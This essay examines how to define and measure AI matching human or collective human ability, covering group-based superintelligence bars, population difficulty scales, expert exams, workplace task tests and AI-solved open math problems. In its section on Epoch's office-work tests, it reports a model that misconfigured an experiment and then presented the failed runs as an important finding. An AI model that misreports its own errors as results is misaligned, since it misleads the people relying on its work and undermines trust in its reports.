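Altman's sentence about 2035 belongs in the last row if he meant what everyone in 2025 could achieve together. If he meant how much thinking they do, it doesn't belong on this ladder, which ranks the quality of results rather than the amount of work.

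### DeepMind's bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues give the most detailed version of the group bar. They start from the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or a group of the optimal size. That is nearly the same as G(t). As a minimum, they say an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology, education and textbooks of 2010. They have in mind a group about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They add that the ASI should be faster, say by a factor of ten or more, so that it needs at most a year for the experts' decade of work.

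If there are 30,000 experts, they put in 300,000 person-years, which the world's population lives through in about twenty minutes. Although this is a tiny fraction of humanity's time, the quality of the group's work may be close to the best that humanity could do, because few problems would benefit from a billion workers, most of them without the right training.

"Well-coordinated" is the most demanding part of the definition. Real research fields duplicate work, compete for grants and sometimes hide results from rivals. An AI system could outperform every real field and still fall short of this ideal one, and nobody can run an experiment to measure the gap. The achievements of real groups give only a lower limit on G(t). If an AI system solves a problem that a large field has worked on for decades, that is good evidence that it would outperform a well-coordinated group too. The evidence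 is weaker if only a few people had worked on the problem seriously.

The definition also compares AI with humans on one problem at a time, while humanity works on many thousands at once. An ASI might beat any research field on whichever problem its owners chose and still lack the computing power to replace all fields at once.

Genewein and colleagues recognise a system between their AGI and ASI that works at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks. They would also call this a form of superintelligence, which seems fair because no person is an expert in everything. The AI with three scores of 8 is almost such a system.

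### Why the date has to be frozen

Unless the comparison group is tied to a fixed date, its score keeps rising as people's tools improve, and once AI counts as one of those tools, an AI system can match the group but never beat it. Let A(t) be the best AI system's score on a task in year t, and let G(t) be the group's score that year. The group could give the task to the system and submit its answer, so G(t) is at least as high as A(t). Genewein and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, in which people match ASI at any task by building an ASI and asking it.

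They chose 2010 to close this loophole, because they think ten years would not be enough to build ASI with the technology of that time. History offers some support for this, since the ten years after 2010 led to GPT-3, a language model far short of ASI, though without tens of thousands of coordinated experts working on the problem.

If the comparison date is early, the AI could win by recalling answers found since then. A model trained on text from 2025 may have read the solutions to problems that a team with 2010 textbooks would have to solve from scratch. To test ability and not just access to later discoveries, the examiners would need problems that are still unsolved when the AI attempts them. They would then have to estimate how the 2010 team would have done.

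Altman's date of 2025 makes human ability easier to observe, but hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by then. If "everyone in 2025" may use the AI of 2025, the human baseline already includes some AI ability. If they may not, someone has to estimate how well programmers who worked with AI every day would have done without it. Either rule works if the forecaster states it in advance.

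Genewein and colleagues also consider a test that needs no date. Under their "human obsolescence" definition, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. A system that passed would have at least roughly matched the group, because a well-organised group could always ignore the system and hand in its own answer. But a system could fail even if it were far better than the people in the group, because they might still improve its work.

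To apply the test, we need a measure of how much people add. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, has a formula for how much a system gains from using several agents on a task instead of one, with the same total budget. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and a rule that counts losses as zero, it is:

gain = (best team score − solo score) / (1 − solo score)

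Scores run from 0 to 1, so the gain is the share of the gap to a perfect score that teamwork closes. The same formula could measure what people add to an AI system. If the system scores 0.90 alone and 0.92 with a hundred experts, the experts have closed a fifth of the gap, so they are not obsolete.

Researchers could run the obsolescence test with living people, which is an advantage. But the test has to cover nearly every kind of task, since a pocket calculator already passes on arithmetic. It is also very strict, because a system might outdo any research field and still fail if a nurse can tell it something about a patient that is in no record. Genewein and colleagues expect this bar to be higher than their 2010 one, perhaps much higher if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also warn against taking the test's name literally, because even a system that gained nothing from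 human thinking would need people to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. They keep the 2010 version, which seems better for a forecast about matching humanity. The obsolescence test is more useful for predicting whether experts will still contribute to the work.

### Whether "human level" has a fixed meaning

*The Relativity of AGI* rejects "human-level intelligence" as a definition because people differ too much to provide a fixed standard. But the paper says a claim of general ability becomes meaningful once it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how performance is scored, and the limits on computing, memory, attempts, time and tools. Without these, the claim is undefined and no evidence could settle it. A comparison with humans must also specify which people and what date. For example, "better than the median of 500 practising tax lawyers, given one day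 and the software of 2025" has a fixed meaning.

The objection only partly applies to the upper bars, because the best person or group at a task doesn't have to be typical of anyone. But these bars depend more on the budget. With unlimited time, G(t) would include everything people could ever achieve, so Genewein and colleagues need their ten-year limit.

*The Relativity of AGI* also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks and does exactly that. If one task in a hundred changes from a kind it always handles to a kind it always fails, its success rate falls to 94%. This is a good reason to distrust narrow passes, but it matters little for a system with a wide margin, because changing 1% of the tasks can't move the success rate by more than one percentage point. A forecast should therefore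 require a clear margin over the human bar.

Whether current AI systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. It failed under definitions like the DeepMind levels, psychological tests like those of Hendrycks and colleagues, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Some of these results could change, because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone. But even if AI systems improved, the definitions would still measure different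 things.

### Whether intelligence belongs to individuals

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to treating intelligence as a property of one isolated person or machine. Most benchmarks test a single model, although people do much of their thinking in work teams, academic communities and countries. If they are right, an AI system that beats every individual may still match only a small part of what humanity can do. They note that Bostrom is an exception, since he also compares machines with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, but they think that standard would be difficult and perhaps impossible to measure.

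The objection is valid against the lower bars, and it is the main reason for defining a group bar. A group bar is hard to measure, but researchers can start with small teams and move to larger ones. They could give the same problems to teams of five, 50 and 500 people, keep the total number of working hours the same, and see whether larger teams do better. If scores stop rising at 50, an experiment could probably measure the bar for that kind of problem. If scores are still rising at 500, the bar remains unknown.

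A harder version of the objection concerns problems where people disagree about what counts as a solution. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way of using social intelligence. On this view, people learn which goals are worth pursuing partly by arguing about them. One of their examples is a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one person per household, and custom favoured men. Excluding women made the groups less efficient and less fair.

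The group bar can account for the loss of efficiency, because a group that included the women would have managed the forest better and scored higher. It can't account for the unfairness so easily, because G(t) depends on everyone accepting the scoring rule, and villagers in a dispute over a forest may disagree about that rule. A forecaster can leave such problems out and make a narrower claim, or can let the people affected judge the results. If those people care about having a say in the decision, a better plan from an AI system won't be enough to satisfy them.

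## Measuring task difficulty against the world population

The DeepMind levels compare AI systems with a different group of people for each skill. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose using everyone alive as the comparison group for every task. They estimate the share of the world's people who would succeed at a task and convert it into a level, so rarer abilities get higher levels. They use the world population in 2025, which is also Altman's reference date.

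### From a test question to a level

The method starts with questions that many people have already answered. Romero and colleagues took them from five sources and left out any that need a picture.

| Source | Who answered | Questions used |
|---|---|---|
| PISA 2009, an international school test | 15-year-olds in 57 countries | 64 |
| TIMSS 2003 and 2011, tests of school mathematics and science | Children aged about 9–10 and 13–14 | 300 |
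| ICAR, a free alternative to commercial IQ tests | Two large samples with an average age of about 25, and two small ones | 25 |
| UK Biobank, a British health study | 168,415 people aged 40 to 69 | 13 |
| ReliabilityBench, a test for language models | 189 people in the US and UK | 401 |

A language model then rates how much each question demands on 18 scales. These come from ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), a method that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes (its "volume"). Each scale has a rubric that describes the levels from 0 to "5+". For knowledge of natural science, the paper's examples run from the parts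 of a plant at level 1, through Newton's laws at level 3, to string theory at level 5+.

To check the ratings, five people rated 50 questions on each scale. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, their agreement with each other averaged 0.83, and the language model's agreement with their joint verdict averaged 0.86. The ratings also help predict whether AI systems will succeed at new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The scales therefore seem to capture something real about difficulty, at least for AI, but neither check shows how many people could do a task at a given level.

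This requires p, the share of all people who would succeed at a task, which Romero and colleagues estimated with language models. In one PISA question, for example, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed using a formula that links his steps per minute to the length of his pace, and 19% of the 15-year-olds who took the test got it right. The researchers gave a language model the question, the 19% success rate and a description of the pupils, and asked for the chance that a random person anywhere in the world in 2025 would succeed in similar exam conditions. They told it to allow for age, access to schooling, forgetting, health and cognitive decline. They put such questions to five models, in 27 different wordings.

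The last step converts p into a level:

L = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which success becomes rarer from one level to the next. In base 10, a task that one person in a thousand can do is at level 3, because −log₁₀(0.001) = 3. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a task that only one of them can do is at level −log₁₀(1/8,200,000,000), or about 9.9.

| Share of people who succeed | Number of people | Level in base 10 |
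|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4.1 billion | 0.3 |
| One in ten | 820 million | 1 |
| One in a thousand | 8.2 million | 3 |
| One in a million | 8,200 | 6 |
| The last living person | 1 | 9.9 |

Romero and colleagues also use a second formula, log_B(√B/p), which puts every task half a level higher. The extra half probably comes from a rule in Zhou and colleagues that places a task at level L if a random sample of 10^L people has a 95% chance of including someone who succeeds. This requires about 3 in every 10^L people to be able to do the task, and 3 is close to √10 (about 3.2). Zhou and colleagues also offer a looser rule of thumb, one person in 10^(L−1). Depending on the version, "level 3" can mean one person in 1,000, one in about 320, or one in 100. From here on, a population level means −log_B(p).

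### How accurate the population estimates are

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so nobody can check p directly. Romero and colleagues tested an easier estimate. They told each model how one subgroup had done, such as women or the pupils of one country, and asked it to predict the result for everyone who took the test. The five models' average errors were 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, 9 to 11 on PISA, and 12 to 16 on TIMSS.

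If we make no adjustment and assume that everyone did as well as the subgroup, the average error is about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The models roughly halved this error on ICAR. On TIMSS, the best two models barely improved on it and the other three did worse.

The TIMSS results also varied by country. In a cluster that includes the United States, England, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, the models' estimates correlated at about 0.59 with the real results. In another, which includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt, Morocco and Indonesia, the correlation was about 0.02, so the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions pupils found harder. Romero and colleagues reply that the method fails predictably, as cultural distance from the models' training data grows, and that better data and calibration could probably fix it. That may be true, but only about one person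 in 20 lives in the five English-speaking countries, so a world average depends mostly on everyone else. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that Western schooling may end up as the scales' standard for difficulty.

The models gave different estimates of the whole world's success rate. On the TIMSS questions, one model's estimates differed from the pupils' results by an average of 9 points, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. The paper reports these gaps as errors, but the true world rate is unknown, so they seem to show only how far each model's estimates for the world are from the pupils' results.

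For easy questions, even a disagreement this large changes the level only a little. Suppose 60% of pupils answer a question correctly, and one model estimates that 51% of the world would, while another estimates 16%. In base 10 the levels are 0.3 and 0.8, only half a level apart. But for a rare ability, an error of just 3 percentage points, as small as the best result on ICAR, matters much more. If one person in a thousand can do a task and the model's estimate is 3.1%, the task drops from level 3 to level 1.5. For the upper part of the scale, the models would have to get the ratio right, distinguishing one in a thousand from one in thirty, for example, and the published tests provide little evidence on whether they can.

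It is also odd to use language models to build the human scale on which researchers will then measure language models. Romero and colleagues deny that this is circular, pointing out that we could define a unit of length from the average human foot and then use it to measure feet. The analogy is a good defense of the choice of unit, but it assumes that someone has measured the feet properly, and here language models do much of the measuring. The researchers also argue on practical grounds that testing an unbiased sample of the whole world would cost far more, and that others can check and improve their estimates wherever real results exist.

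Another objection is that a random sample of humanity includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. Romero and colleagues raise this themselves, and compare choosing a population to choosing the metre or the Celsius degree as a unit. Once the scale exists, anyone can place a narrower group on it, such as healthy adults or students. The effect is also small. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and if none of them could do a task, leaving them out would lower its level by only about 0.1.

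### Why the steps differ in size

Each step up a rubric was meant to make success ten times rarer, which corresponds to a base of 10. To test this, Romero and colleagues took each scale in turn and kept only the questions that made no higher demand on any other scale. They averaged the estimated difficulty at each rubric level and fitted a straight line through the averages. For knowledge, one step up the rubric raised the base-10 difficulty by 0.71, so success became about 5.1 times rarer (10^0.71), and this factor is the fitted base.

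The last column below divides 9.9 by the logarithm of each base to show the level that only one living person would reach if the step size stayed constant.

| Scale | Fitted base | Level of the last living person |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | 6.6 |
| Attention | 17 | 8.0 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | 12 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 14 |
| Forming new concepts | 3.2 | 20 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 41 |
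| Comprehension | 1.6 | 49 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 99 |

An AI system at level 6 would therefore be close to the best person alive on volume but far below the best on knowledge. Readers can't interpret a forecast that AI will reach "level 10" without knowing the base.

The spread also shows how little weight the fitted lines can bear. It is hard to believe in 99 levels of spatial reasoning. At the other extreme, the volume rubric starts level 5 at 16 hours of work for a competent person, and each further level takes ten times as long. On the fitted base, the longest task that anyone alive could finish would take about four months of full-time work, or somewhat under two years if we also count the line's starting point. Many people have written a doctoral thesis that took longer. (For knowledge, the starting point matters less, and moves the last person from 14 to about 13.)

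Romero and colleagues take a low base as a sign that highly rated questions are easier than the rubric assumes, and that levels 4 and 5 need harder examples. Guessing may also contribute. The ICAR and UK Biobank questions are all multiple choice, and if a question has four options, about a quarter of people who guess at random will get it right. This keeps the question at or below about level 0.6, however hard it is, unless a wrong option is especially tempting. The fitted line slopes downwards for a separate scale on understanding other people's minds, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of questions at levels 3 and 4.

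Knowledge has one of the better fits, and the paper concludes that its scale needs no correction. Yet the choice of base matters a great deal. Level 5 means one person in about 3,400 (2.4 million people worldwide) with base 5.1, but one in 100,000 (82,000 people) with base 10.

### The missing upper half

Most of these questions come from tests for schoolchildren or the general public, so nearly all the human data lie at the bottom of the scale. The walking-speed problem, which four in five pupils failed, would be at level 0.7 if the world's population did as well as those pupils. Even with much harder questions, the number of people tested would limit the levels researchers could measure. If only one of the 168,415 participants in UK Biobank had solved a question, its estimated level would be about 5.2. Researchers would have to test tens of millions of randomly chosen people to observe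 a level 7 ability.

The knowledge rubric stops at "graduate education or beyond". In base 5.1, that leaves nine levels undescribed between a good graduate student and the most knowledgeable person alive, and these are the levels that matter for claims about matching humanity. In the *Nature* version of the ADeLe paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they have very few good questions at level 5 or above and that the scales need to go higher.

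AI systems have already reached this gap. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the research blog of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, follows the ADeLe scores of 21 language models over time. A model's score on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. The best models now score above 5 on every scale, but no question is rated above 5, so their scores depend on extending a curve past the hardest questions. The post also does not use the estimates for the whole population, which it calls "too fragile for now". Instead, it compares the models with the real results of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 TIMSS questions, and finds that the models overtook good pupils between mid-2023 and mid-2024 on every ability it could compare. This result is solid, but it concerns a level that AI passed long ago.

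For rare abilities, it would probably be better to count people than to test them. If specialists agree that about 200 mathematicians in the world can follow a certain proof, the proof's level in base 10 is −log₁₀(200/8,200,000,000), or about 7.6. The count would be rough, but if the true number were 100 or 400, the level would change by only 0.3. Expert exams could supply harder questions if somebody also estimated how many people could answer them.

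Counting the people who can do a task measures how rare the ability is, and rare abilities aren't always difficult. If four people live in a house, knowing which of its stairs creaks is at level 9.3, higher than the proof. ADeLe partly deals with this because its rubrics rate what a task demands regardless of who can do it, so they would rate the stair very low where the population level rates it very high. The rubric is the better guide for a forecast about problem-solving, but knowledge like this should count in a forecast about everything humanity knows.

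### Tasks that no one person can do

The scale ends with the best individual at each task. If nobody can do a task alone, p is zero and the formula gives an infinite level. Building an airliner therefore gets the same infinite level as a task that all of humanity working together could not do.

A task can go past the end of the scale without requiring any extraordinary skill. Suppose a project needs four unrelated skills, and one person in a thousand has each of them. If the skills are independent, the chance that a random person has all four is (1/1,000)⁴, or one in a trillion. That is level 12 in base 10, and the expected number of such people in the world is only about 0.008. In practice skills tend to go together, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. But 8.2 million people have each skill, so a team of four could do the project with each member having only one of the skills. An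 AI system at level 3 in all four skills could do it too. Outperforming every living individual on a task like this would be useful, but it would be weak evidence that the system could match a research field, let alone humanity.

The sampling rule in Zhou and colleagues doesn't measure what groups can do, because it counts a success only if someone among 10^L people can do the task alone. Ten billion people working separately would still fail at the airliner. To rank tasks beyond level 9.9, researchers would need a different measure, such as the smallest team that could do the job and how long it would take.

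## Tests of expert knowledge and of unsolved problems

The population scale has hardly any questions above the level of a good graduate student. To test AI beyond that level, researchers can ask specialists for questions that only a few people could answer, or give a model a problem that nobody has solved.

### Exams written by specialists

Humanity's Last Exam is probably the best-known expert exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. In one, the test-taker has to translate an inscription in Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and in another, say how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Nearly 1,000 specialists in about 50 countries wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

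Each question needed a short answer that other specialists could verify and that a quick web search would not turn up. Question writers tried their questions on several leading models, and the organisers rejected any that the models got right. More than 70,000 such attempts left about 13,000 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final set.

SuperGPQA, also from 2025, covers more fields but is less selective. A team from the research group M-A-P, the company ByteDance and other organisations collected 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate-level fields, including some that exam writers usually ignore, such as light industry. Experts turned material from textbooks and other reliable sources into questions with about ten options each. They also used language models' answers to find questions that looked too easy or wrong.

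When the exams came out, OpenAI's o1 answered about 8% of Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 answered about 62% of SuperGPQA. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without search or other tools. Scores in mathematics have risen faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of about 50 problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI, each meant to be about as hard as a piece of research. The record score was 13% in October 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a 2026 model, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98%.

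A broad exam of this kind comes close to the individual bar, the score of the best person at each task, because every question comes from somebody who knows the subject well. No single person could do well on the whole exam. Suppose a chemist knows one of SuperGPQA's 285 fields perfectly and guesses everywhere else. If all the fields had the same number of questions and every question had ten options, the chemist's expected score would be:

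1/285 × 100% + 284/285 × 10% ≈ 10.3%

DeepSeek-R1 scored six times as much, but if it got 62% in every field, it would still score below a specialist in each. A model reaches the individual bar only when it scores close to the maximum in every field.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether an AI matches the best person in each field, since the author of a question may not be that person. Each question needs only one person to answer it, so the exam can't test whether an AI matches what people can do as a group.

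### Why exam scores can mislead

Rejecting every question that models can answer raises the share of questions whose official answers are wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question stays in. Suppose five of 100 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the other 95. The filter leaves 19 sound questions and all five bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to 21%.

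Human reviewers can remove some of these, but for Humanity's Last Exam they did not have to check an author's reasoning in full if that would take more than about five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and found published evidence against about 29% of the official answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the expected answer was oganesson, an element that physicists have made only a few atoms of. The exam's organisers checked a similar group of subjects themselves and estimated that about 18% of the answers were disputed.

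If 18% of the answers are wrong, someone who knew all the correct answers would score 82%. A higher score would be a warning sign, because the model must either have seen the official answers or have made the same mistakes as the authors. Faulty benchmarks are common. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI's latest reviews verified one benchmark and judged three to be flawed, while four others provided too little information to judge.

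Leaked questions push scores up, and Burnell and colleagues point out that many of the best benchmarks are fully public, so a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. They want examiners to keep the questions private and an independent third party to audit the questions and the results. A model with search tools can also look up answers posted online. Burnell and colleagues still think it makes more sense to test the whole system than to ban the tools, because developers increasingly build tools into their systems and may not reveal how the parts work together.

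An ordinary exam score also doesn't show which errors were confident. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam asked each model how sure it was of its answers, and the early models were typically very sure and wrong, with an average gap of more than 70 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. Most exams score a wrong answer the same as a blank. If each wrong answer lost a point instead, a model with 40 right answers and 60 wrong ones would score −20, while a chemist who answered ten questions correctly and left the other 90 blank would score +10. This matters when comparing models with groups of experts, because a group depends on its members admitting what they don't know and passing the question to somebody who does.

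Finally, an exam question needs an answer that people can write in one line and agree on. This requirement favours mathematics, which supplies about 41% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The requirement also excludes most tacit and local knowledge, and every decision on which good experts disagree.

### A test on ordinary office work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders mark each result against requirements that they would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

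In October 2026 Epoch gave 11 tasks to six models. The leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for those two successor models and four others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then led Epoch's index of general capability, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

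Hong and colleagues warn that 65% does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. A model can also meet most requirements but complete few whole tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). To meet all ten in half of such tasks, it would need a 93% chance on each. In practice failures tend to occur together, so the real odds are better than this calculation suggests, but a model's score can still rise a lot before it completes many tasks. Near the top of the scale, a small further improvement could automate many tasks at once.

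Most of the examples published in October suggest that the models failed for reasons other than lacking knowledge that Epoch's staff pick up on the job. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented the failed runs as an important finding about the models, a mistake that someone who had never worked at Epoch could have avoided.

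In another example, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many samples of Epoch's style. Its chart contained so much information that it was hard to read, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. The model failed to pick up the style even though it had the relevant local material, so the failure is closer to a lack of tacit skill than to a lack of facts. Hong and colleagues say the models generally did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement or learn from examples. They don't name missing local knowledge as a cause.

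Missing insider knowledge may still have contributed to the models' failures. Epoch could find out by giving the same files and instructions to experienced freelancers who have never worked there. If the freelancers passed, the models would have failed because of poor judgement. If the freelancers failed in the same places as the models, the instructions probably left out something that only insiders know.

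Epoch's scores also leave out some of AI's successes. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. As with Humanity's Last Exam, leaving out tasks that AI can do makes it look weaker than it is across the whole job.

GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath, whose problems most mathematicians could not solve, but it could not plan and run a small study to the standard of one research institute's staff. Although eleven tasks are too few to represent office work in general, they show that success on the hardest exams doesn't guarantee success on work that thousands of people can do.

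### Problems that nobody had solved

An unsolved problem has no official answer that could leak or be wrong. Solving one adds to human knowledge, unless someone had already solved it and nobody noticed, as happened with some of the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of the solutions were years old.

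Many of Erdős's problems were also obscure. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would solve these and leave a core of difficult problems that mark the limits of what mathematicians know.

A count of solved problems is more informative if it starts with problems that many people care about. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests using established lists, such as the problems David Hilbert published in 1900, but calls this a crude measure. Counting papers is worse, because submissions to the main preprint server have doubled in some areas within a year and nobody knows how much the extra papers are worth.

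djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, djbinder counts 32 as resolved in the six months before the post, which appeared at the start of December 2026. The total for 1992 to 2025 was lower, and no single year in that period had more than four. Those 34 years averaged less than one problem a year, so the recent rate is at least 70 times as high. AI systems solved some of the problems, and people with a lot of help from AI solved others.

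Mentions are a reasonable guide to how much attention a problem has had, although they favour old problems and fields that publish a lot. They also have little to do with whether a problem suits a computer, so the result is hard to dismiss as a set of easy problems.

Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results in djbinder's count, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. This is some evidence against the more specific doubt that AI might mainly be good at finding counterexamples. The doubt arises because a computer can refute a claim about all whole numbers by searching quickly for one number that breaks it, while proving the claim takes an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

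The most famous result is the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread out, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a simple formula by much more than √x. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed, lists a version in the proof-checking language Lean from about two weeks later. It also reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided who should get the money, because its rules were written before AI could do such work.

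OpenAI had produced a much larger batch of results on 6 October, covering 372 open problems according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model fully solved about 63% of these, or roughly 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, close to djbinder's figure. The average result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, so it did not require a huge team of agents.

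For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean. A Lean proof spells out each logical step so that a small, well-tested program can check it. A successful check guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to compare that statement with the original problem, because a translation error could make the problem easier. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

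Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) quotes mathematicians who were mostly reacting within two or three days. Tim Santens singled out a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had thought was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found his favourite technique in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in his view, could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He also found in the solutions a paper in which he and Sabine Braun had used the technique, and another in which Hannah Alpert had extended their work.

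This is good evidence that AI can draw out some of humanity's distributed knowledge. The technique and the problems were both in print, but apparently nobody had put them together. Combining them produced a proof, which goes further than the promising guess that came from Swanson's work on fish oil.

### How far the proofs go

On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge and Claude together clearly did better than mathematicians had done in 167 years of work. They had tools and theorems that earlier mathematicians lacked, and a real field's results give only a lower limit on the group bar, but few human achievements could set that limit higher. A comparison of AI with humanity also has to establish what Alpöge contributed, because that determines how much credit belongs to AI alone.

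Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems, so the 372 papers represent results on only about 9% of them. The rate in an earlier announcement was 45%. A forecaster who saw only the papers might think the model could solve almost any open problem.

Yet 9% is impressive in one sense, because humanity's score on the same list was zero. It had to be, since the list contained only unsolved problems. Such a list can show that AI solves problems that people haven't, but it favours AI because it leaves out any problems that people have solved and AI couldn't. Adding old problems wouldn't be a simple fix, because the model has probably read the solutions.

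Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, but people still need a lot of time to check it when no Lean proof is available. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, Johnson describes how 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten hard problems from the First Proof project. Between them, four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the problems.

In most other fields, no program can check the answers. Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes two attempts to deal with this. The first is a set of 12 hard biology problems that the scientist Samuel Rodriques published after the progress in mathematics. He included only questions that an ordinary laboratory can settle within days or weeks. This makes the results trustworthy but excludes questions such as whether a drug taken in middle age prevents dementia, which might take 30 years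 to answer.

The second attempt is ScientistTwo, a Google system that takes a research problem from a human expert, runs experiments and writes papers. AI reviewers scored its papers higher than human papers that leading conferences had accepted. These scores are much weaker evidence than a proof, because an AI system might write papers that AI reviewers score highly even though the papers are wrong.

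Torres also reports a discovery in which AI sped up the search far more than the experiments that followed. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work and have not yet found out what the system does.

Counting discoveries can also exaggerate their importance. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* gives the example of software flaws. The number reported each year has grown quickly, partly because of AI, but the number attackers are known to exploit has grown much more slowly.

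The same question arises in mathematics. One of OpenAI's results is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points, and mathematicians had long wondered whether anything could beat it. The new method reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to very slightly less than 1. Even with a billion data points and steps that took no longer than before, it would save less than a billionth of the work.

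In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) agrees that nobody will use this algorithm soon, and says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he thinks people who make much of this misunderstand how mathematics progresses. He expects that if mathematicians absorbed the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would find many uses for them, some practical. That seems likely, since this has often happened before. But it also means that the proofs so far count as new knowledge, and only to a small extent as accomplishment in Altman's sense.

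None of these results establishes breadth. Thirty-two problems from many areas of mathematics provide a lot of evidence about mathematical ability, but little about whether the same systems could run a hospital, settle a land dispute or design a chart that Epoch would publish.

### Tests by date

Examiners can also use problems that people have already solved, by training a model only on texts from before a certain year and asking it to find what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a version of this test at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. He would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

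General relativity is a good choice because a model could test the theory against facts already known in 1911, so the examiners would not have to run a new experiment. Astronomers had found that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory accounts for the difference.

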